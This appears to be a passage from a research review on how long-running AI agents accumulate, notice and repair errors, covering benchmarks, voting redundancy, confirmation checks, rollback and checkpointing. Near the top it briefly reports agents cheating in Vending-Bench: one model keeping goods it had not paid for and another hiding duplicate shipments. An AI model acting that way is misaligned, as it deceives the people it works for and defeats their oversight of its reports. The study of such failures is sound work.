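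Newer models do better on a harder version of Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515. The most recent tests, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), give averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Opus 5 made $11,182. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

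These balances show that agents can now keep a business going for a simulated year, but they don't measure how many errors the agents make or repair. An agent may earn less because it negotiates badly, even if it never loses track of its stock, or earn more because it cheats. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and that Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

### Persistence, growth and missing feedback

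In these records, "error accumulation" can mean that a wrong belief persists, that consequences multiply, or that nothing is there to correct the agent. Only multiplying consequences resemble the exponential growth of chaotic systems.

The agent that waited for Alex Turner had a persistent error. Its growth factor in the basic recurrence is 1, like that of the ledger counter that stayed exactly 10 too high. A persistent error can still do a lot of damage, because every later step may be wasted. In the website example the damage grew, but only linearly, by about one page for each page written.

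Errors would grow exponentially only if they kept producing new ones. If a wrong table feeds three reports and every report feeds three more, the number of newly affected reports goes from 3 to 9 to 27. If the table feeds twelve reports that nobody uses for anything else, the error spreads no further. Wang and colleagues found that agents kept and reused a wrong state in 74 of the 95 runs, but that one error influenced several later events in only 23. Even in those 23 runs, errors may not have grown exponentially. The chains from fault to symptom had a median of five recorded links, too few to distinguish exponential from linear growth.

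The vending machine run in which the agent tried to contact the FBI looks more like error growth, since one false belief led to others and each action was more extreme than the last. It might also be a case of self-conditioning. But one dramatic run isn't enough to establish a growth rate.

Missing feedback lets errors persist or grow, though it doesn't create them. In 27 of the 95 runs, nothing in the transcript contradicted the error before the end, so a new test or a fresh look at the environment might have helped. In 60 runs, evidence against the error was already in an agent's input. The agent may ignore another warning of the same kind, so stopping the run until it has changed the contradicted belief would make more sense.

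An error whose consequences grow needs correcting sooner than one that only persists. An agent that finds a persisting error ten steps late loses about ten steps of work, but if the consequences double at every step, the repair is by then about a thousand times larger than it would have been at first. Counting the wrong files or records after every step would show which pattern applies to a given task.

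## Trials of correction, rollback and redundancy in agents

A fair comparison of how well agents recover from errors puts them in the same state just after the same error. Records of ordinary runs can't provide this comparison, because each agent makes different errors at different times. Recent trials do provide it, and they also measure noticing an error, locating it and repairing its effects separately, instead of combining them in a single recovery rate.

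### Noticing, locating and repairing

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves in customer service, scripted tool-use tasks and personal apps. They saved the history and the environment's state right after each error. Models then continued from these points with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of that action, or with a repair plan. For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In customer service, it also had to tell the user about the error.

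| | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol: error corrected | 21% | 21% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| All 12 models: error corrected | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| All 12 models: complete recovery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

Telling agents that they had made an error barely helped, and for most models neither did telling them where it was. This suggests that failing to notice errors wasn't the main reason agents failed. The repair plan helped much more, but it also describes what the wrong action changed, so part of its benefit may come from a better diagnosis. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model, is a partial exception. In customer service, its rate of complete recovery rose with every level of help, from 21% to 24%, 29% and 34%.

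An agent can also correct an error and still fail the task. With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer-service errors but never met the user's request in those runs. In the personal apps, by contrast, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, including some where a duplicate payment remained. A benchmark that scores only the final result counts those 40 runs as full successes.

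These rates are far below the 55% of errors that agents corrected unaided in the desktop tasks of *When to Intervene?*, but they aren't comparable, because Dokme and colleagues selected only errors that still needed repair, and most models had to continue from another model's history. The errors also included 15 that the researchers proved had no fix. They carried out a working fix for 57 others and could not determine whether the remaining 57 had one. Where a fix was known, the best model completed 54% of recoveries in customer service and tool use with a plan.

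In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) examined whether recovery gets harder once errors have spread. Their agents work from a plan in which some subtasks run in parallel and others depend on earlier results. The error lies in the most recent round at the easier level, while at the harder level errors have carried over several rounds or new ones have been added. The agent must explain what went wrong and write a new plan, and a language model scores the response from 0 to 100. The last two columns give scores at the harder level.

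| Model | Recent error | Errors over several rounds | Diagnosis | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash (thinking) | 68.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 80.8 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.0 | 36.9 | 40.4 | 25.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about 3% of its score at the harder level, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini lost 12%. The harder level often adds errors as well as spreading them, so the effect of spreading alone may be even smaller than these losses. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors best of the models tested but replanned worse than several others.

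Every model's plans went on to complete at least 88% of the tasks, despite the low replanning scores. The plans lost points for needless changes and extra rounds, which matter more when each round costs money. In the two models that Guan and colleagues examined by type of error, redundant tool calls were the hardest to diagnose, probably because an unnecessary call produces no error message. All the tools were simulated, and the scoring model agreed exactly with human graders about 81% of the time.

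### Self-correction since 2023

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models did not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Reviewing an answer can also make a right answer wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and a review corrects a fifth of the wrong ones but spoils one in twenty of the right ones. Accuracy stays at 80%, because the review corrects 4% of all answers and spoils another 4%. If 95% of the answers are right to begin with, a review with the same error and correction rates lowers accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

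A model may fail to correct itself because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objected. When the same claim stood in its own reply, it simply ended the reply there. Tsui measures this gap, the blind spot, as

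1 − (accuracy after its own error)/(accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 models without a thinking mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error would reach it in about 28% when the same error is its own.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the usual training sets, the typical example answer contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the texts used to train reasoning models contain dozens. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 such texts reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that wrong answers in the history did not harm thinking models.

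Planted errors probably exaggerate the effect. When Tsui showed models real errors of their own as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models clearly had the knowledge to correct those errors, but it's impossible to tell whether they had it for the rest. The test also changes both the source of the error and the point at which the model corrects it, because a model corrects a user's error in a new reply but has to correct its own in the middle of one.

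The single word "Wait" helped Tsui's models far more than an explicit notice helped those of Dokme and colleagues. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In Tsui's test, the error comes immediately before "Wait", and the model can repair it by writing a better answer. An agent may have to search a long history for the error and then find actions that reverse its effects.

Training can also improve this kind of recovery, though the gains so far are modest. Guan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on good responses to flawed plans, then on pairs of better and worse responses. Its score rose from 43.9 to 49.1 for recent errors and from 41.7 to 46.4 for errors over several rounds. The training used the same scoring rules as the test, which could have inflated these gains. But the share of tasks completed, which doesn't depend on those rules, also rose from 91.8% to 94.3%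 at the easier level.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) relied on redundancy instead of self-correction. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes in total.

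MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. For each move, the software collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

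1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance that all s moves are right is the chance that voting picks the right move, raised to the power s. With p = 0.999, it is about 35% for a lead of k = 2 votes and 99.9% for k = 3. With p = 0.9, a lead of 8 votes gives about 98%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total number of calls grows as s ln s. Von Neumann's limit for vote counters that can fail doesn't apply, since ordinary software counts the votes.

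The subtasks have to be small because the voters must agree on the whole answer. If each call makes m moves, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p = 0.99 and the same voting lead, making 100 moves per call costs 2.7 times as much as making one per call, and making 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much.

MAKER also discards any answer that has the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to raise the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves, so the errors were not independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run, but without this filter it happened much more often. Even with the filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

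MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode. Three conditions made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. The position of the 20 disks is a short list that contains everything the next call needs, so no call has to read a long history, and none can condition on earlier mistakes. Each position has exactly one right next move under the strategy, so the software can count votes by comparing text.

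The sales agent has none of these advantages. Nobody has divided its work into a million steps with one right answer each, and two correct scripts for cleaning the table would rarely match word for word. It also needs the original export, its notes and its instructions, and it may fail to identify which parts matter. MAKER would also have been vulnerable if its voters had approved a wrong position, because every later call would have started from that position and nothing in the system would have compared it with the original puzzle.

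Meyerson and colleagues concede that a short program can solve the puzzle, which they chose to test how well models carry out instructions. In early experiments, they also had models vote on how to divide a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. It is not yet known whether this approach works for open-ended projects.

### Checks before actions that change something

Voting on every step takes many extra model calls, and most steps in an agent's run only gather information. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrate checks on actions that change the environment's state, such as cancelling a booking. They compared runs on τ-bench with correct reference runs and counted extra or missing actions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, while each extra or missing lookup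 multiplied them by 0.81. An 80% chance of success would fall to 14% in the first case and 76% in the second.

The scoring explains part of this contrast. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so an extra refund almost guarantees failure, while an extra lookup doesn't change the database. The case for checking refunds is still as strong, but the regression can't show how lookups contribute to later mistakes. For example, an agent that misreads a booking may cancel the wrong one several steps later.

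SABER uses a second model to describe each state-changing action in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. It also repeats the relevant rules before such actions and removes old material from the context. Only 14–18% of steps change state, so the user has to answer about once every six turns. In relative terms, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose by 28% on airline tasks, 11% on retail tasks and 7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Claude's rose by 7–9%.

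A confirmation helps only if it adds information. τ-bench's simulated user has a description of the customer's goal and can reject a wrong booking. A real customer who approves everything without reading would delay the task without catching any errors.

Some errors can only be prevented before the agent acts. Dokme and colleagues analyzed 30 tool-use runs state by state. In nine, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and in every case this happened at the wrong action itself. In 14 others, the error was still repairable at the end of the run.

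Song and Cai compared extra verification, exploration, memory and planning, and found that the best choice depended on the task. They score agents by how far their implied picture of a task departs from the true one. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent did best with no intervention or with stronger verification. On household tasks, more exploration or memory worked better. An agent that hasn't found the right cupboard needs to open more of them, because rechecking its beliefs won't tell it where to look. Doing nothing was competitive on the retail tasks, which suggests that verification helped only slightly or unevenly there.

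### Rollback and what to remember

If a check fails, the agent can return to a saved earlier state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) surveys 12 checkpoint systems for agents and finds that some, including the agent framework LangGraph, restore the conversation, the agent's memory and its list of pending steps but not the files in its workspace. When a run resumes from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph repeats all later steps, including any tool calls that made payments.

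Restoring only the environment isn't enough either. In one control experiment, Dokme and colleagues corrected the error in the environment before the agent continued, but in 20 of 180 runs the agent undid the correction at least once. Restoring only the agent's own state leaves errors in the environment, and would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues traced.

When an agent keeps a memory of earlier attempts, as in *AgentRewind*, some of its memories become false after a rollback. Suppose the sales agent learns that dates in the export have the day first, then creates a folder for the corrected reports. After a rollback to a point before the folder was created, the lesson about dates is still true, but the note that the folder exists is false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes storing the two kinds of memory separately, so that a rollback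 reverts statements about the current state to the checkpoint but keeps general lessons.

The same paper observes that AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to decide when to go back. This could be a serious weakness, because an agent that hasn't noticed its error has no reason to ask for a rollback. DART, another system that the AgentRewind paper discusses, can select valid restore points, but it needs a task with clearly defined steps and recovery boundaries.

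### Summaries as lossy checkpoints

Long-running agents also save and restore their state even when no error has occurred. When the context is nearly full, a model replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from the summary. This acts as a checkpoint, but unlike an exact copy, it can omit or change parts of the state.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how summarizing an agent's history affects its performance, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model shorten the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the same environment with only the summary. Its success rate fell to 56.7% on average across 12 summarizing models, and to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5.

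Shortening a history tenfold is severe, and the agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed. Some runs may therefore have failed because the agent took a slightly longer route, not because the summary lost information. But the benchmark tests only one summary per run. If a long run needed three and the losses were independent, a 68.5% success rate per summary would give about a 32% chance of success overall.

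When the summary came late in the run rather than early, average success fell from 53% to 35% on web searches but rose from 64% to 86% on coding tasks. In a search, most of the evidence exists only in the context, so a later summary can lose more of it, whereas much of the progress in coding is already in the files. At the three-quarter point, a coding agent that received the current files but neither the history nor a summary still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% when it had to start again from the original files. An agent that expects to lose its context can therefore checkpoint its work with little effort by keeping intermediate results in files, though the files can also preserve mistakes.

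Chen and colleagues also found that, in failed runs, the agent repeated completed work 18 percentage points more often when a summary had omitted something critical. When the summary had distorted the goal or a constraint, the agent committed to a conclusion without verifying it 10.5 points more often. These are associations among failures, so they don't prove that the summary caused the behavior, but the difference is plausible. An agent can notice that a result is missing and produce it again, though this takes extra steps. If the summary changes "the supplier may be closed" to "the supplier is closed", the agent sees no gap that would prompt it to check again.

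### Restarting after a crash

Crashes are easier to handle because exact records exist. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a method in which software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning and rebuilds its state by using the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. In Prakash's example, an agent obtains quotes for parts, waits two days for a manager's approval, places an order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the agent restarts on the tenth day, it doesn't need new quotes or a second approval.

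Durable execution restores the agent's recorded state, including any errors in it. If the record contains the sales agent's decision to read dates with the month first, the restarted run will repeat that decision at the same point. Even an accurate record can be out of date, for example if the supplier raised its price while the program was down.

A crash is especially dangerous when it comes after an action but before the action is recorded. Suppose the supplier accepts an order, but the program crashes before it stores the confirmation. When the program restarts, its record doesn't show whether the order went through, so it risks a duplicate delivery if it orders again and no delivery if it doesn't.

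The usual protection against duplicate requests is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the program repeats a request. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends that every tool that changes something accept a key, derived from the run and the step number. A supplier that receives the same key twice returns the first result instead of creating a second order. This works when the program repeats the exact request after a crash. After a rollback, though, the agent may replan and order the same parts at a different step, perhaps in a different quantity. The new request has a new key, so the supplier can't tell that it serves the same purpose.

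### Frequency, independence and a safe state

Checkpoint theory requires checks that come often enough, information that doesn't share the agent's errors, and a sound state to return to. MAKER nearly meets all three requirements. It checks every move, its voters rarely make the same mistake, and each vote starts from a position that the previous vote confirmed.

Ordinary agents would need very frequent checks if each check worked only as well as the unaided recoveries in SecondChance. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 21% of errors without help, and a check that did the same would multiply the average error by 0.79. If the error grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, these checks would have to come at least every 2 steps to keep the average error bounded. With a repair plan, the model corrected 43% of errors, and checks that effective would be enough every 5 steps.

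Even this is optimistic, because it treats every check as a new chance to correct the error. Of the 57 errors with a known fix, 12 remained uncorrected in every run by every model, with or without a plan. Repeating the same kind of check wouldn't remove them, however often it ran. Returning to a safe state also requires checkpoints that go back further than the detection delay. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) offers a way to measure this delay in planned workflows, by planting a wrong value and counting the dependent steps from there to the first check that fails. For the sales agent, a wrong date format that passes every check until the monthly totals would have a long delay.
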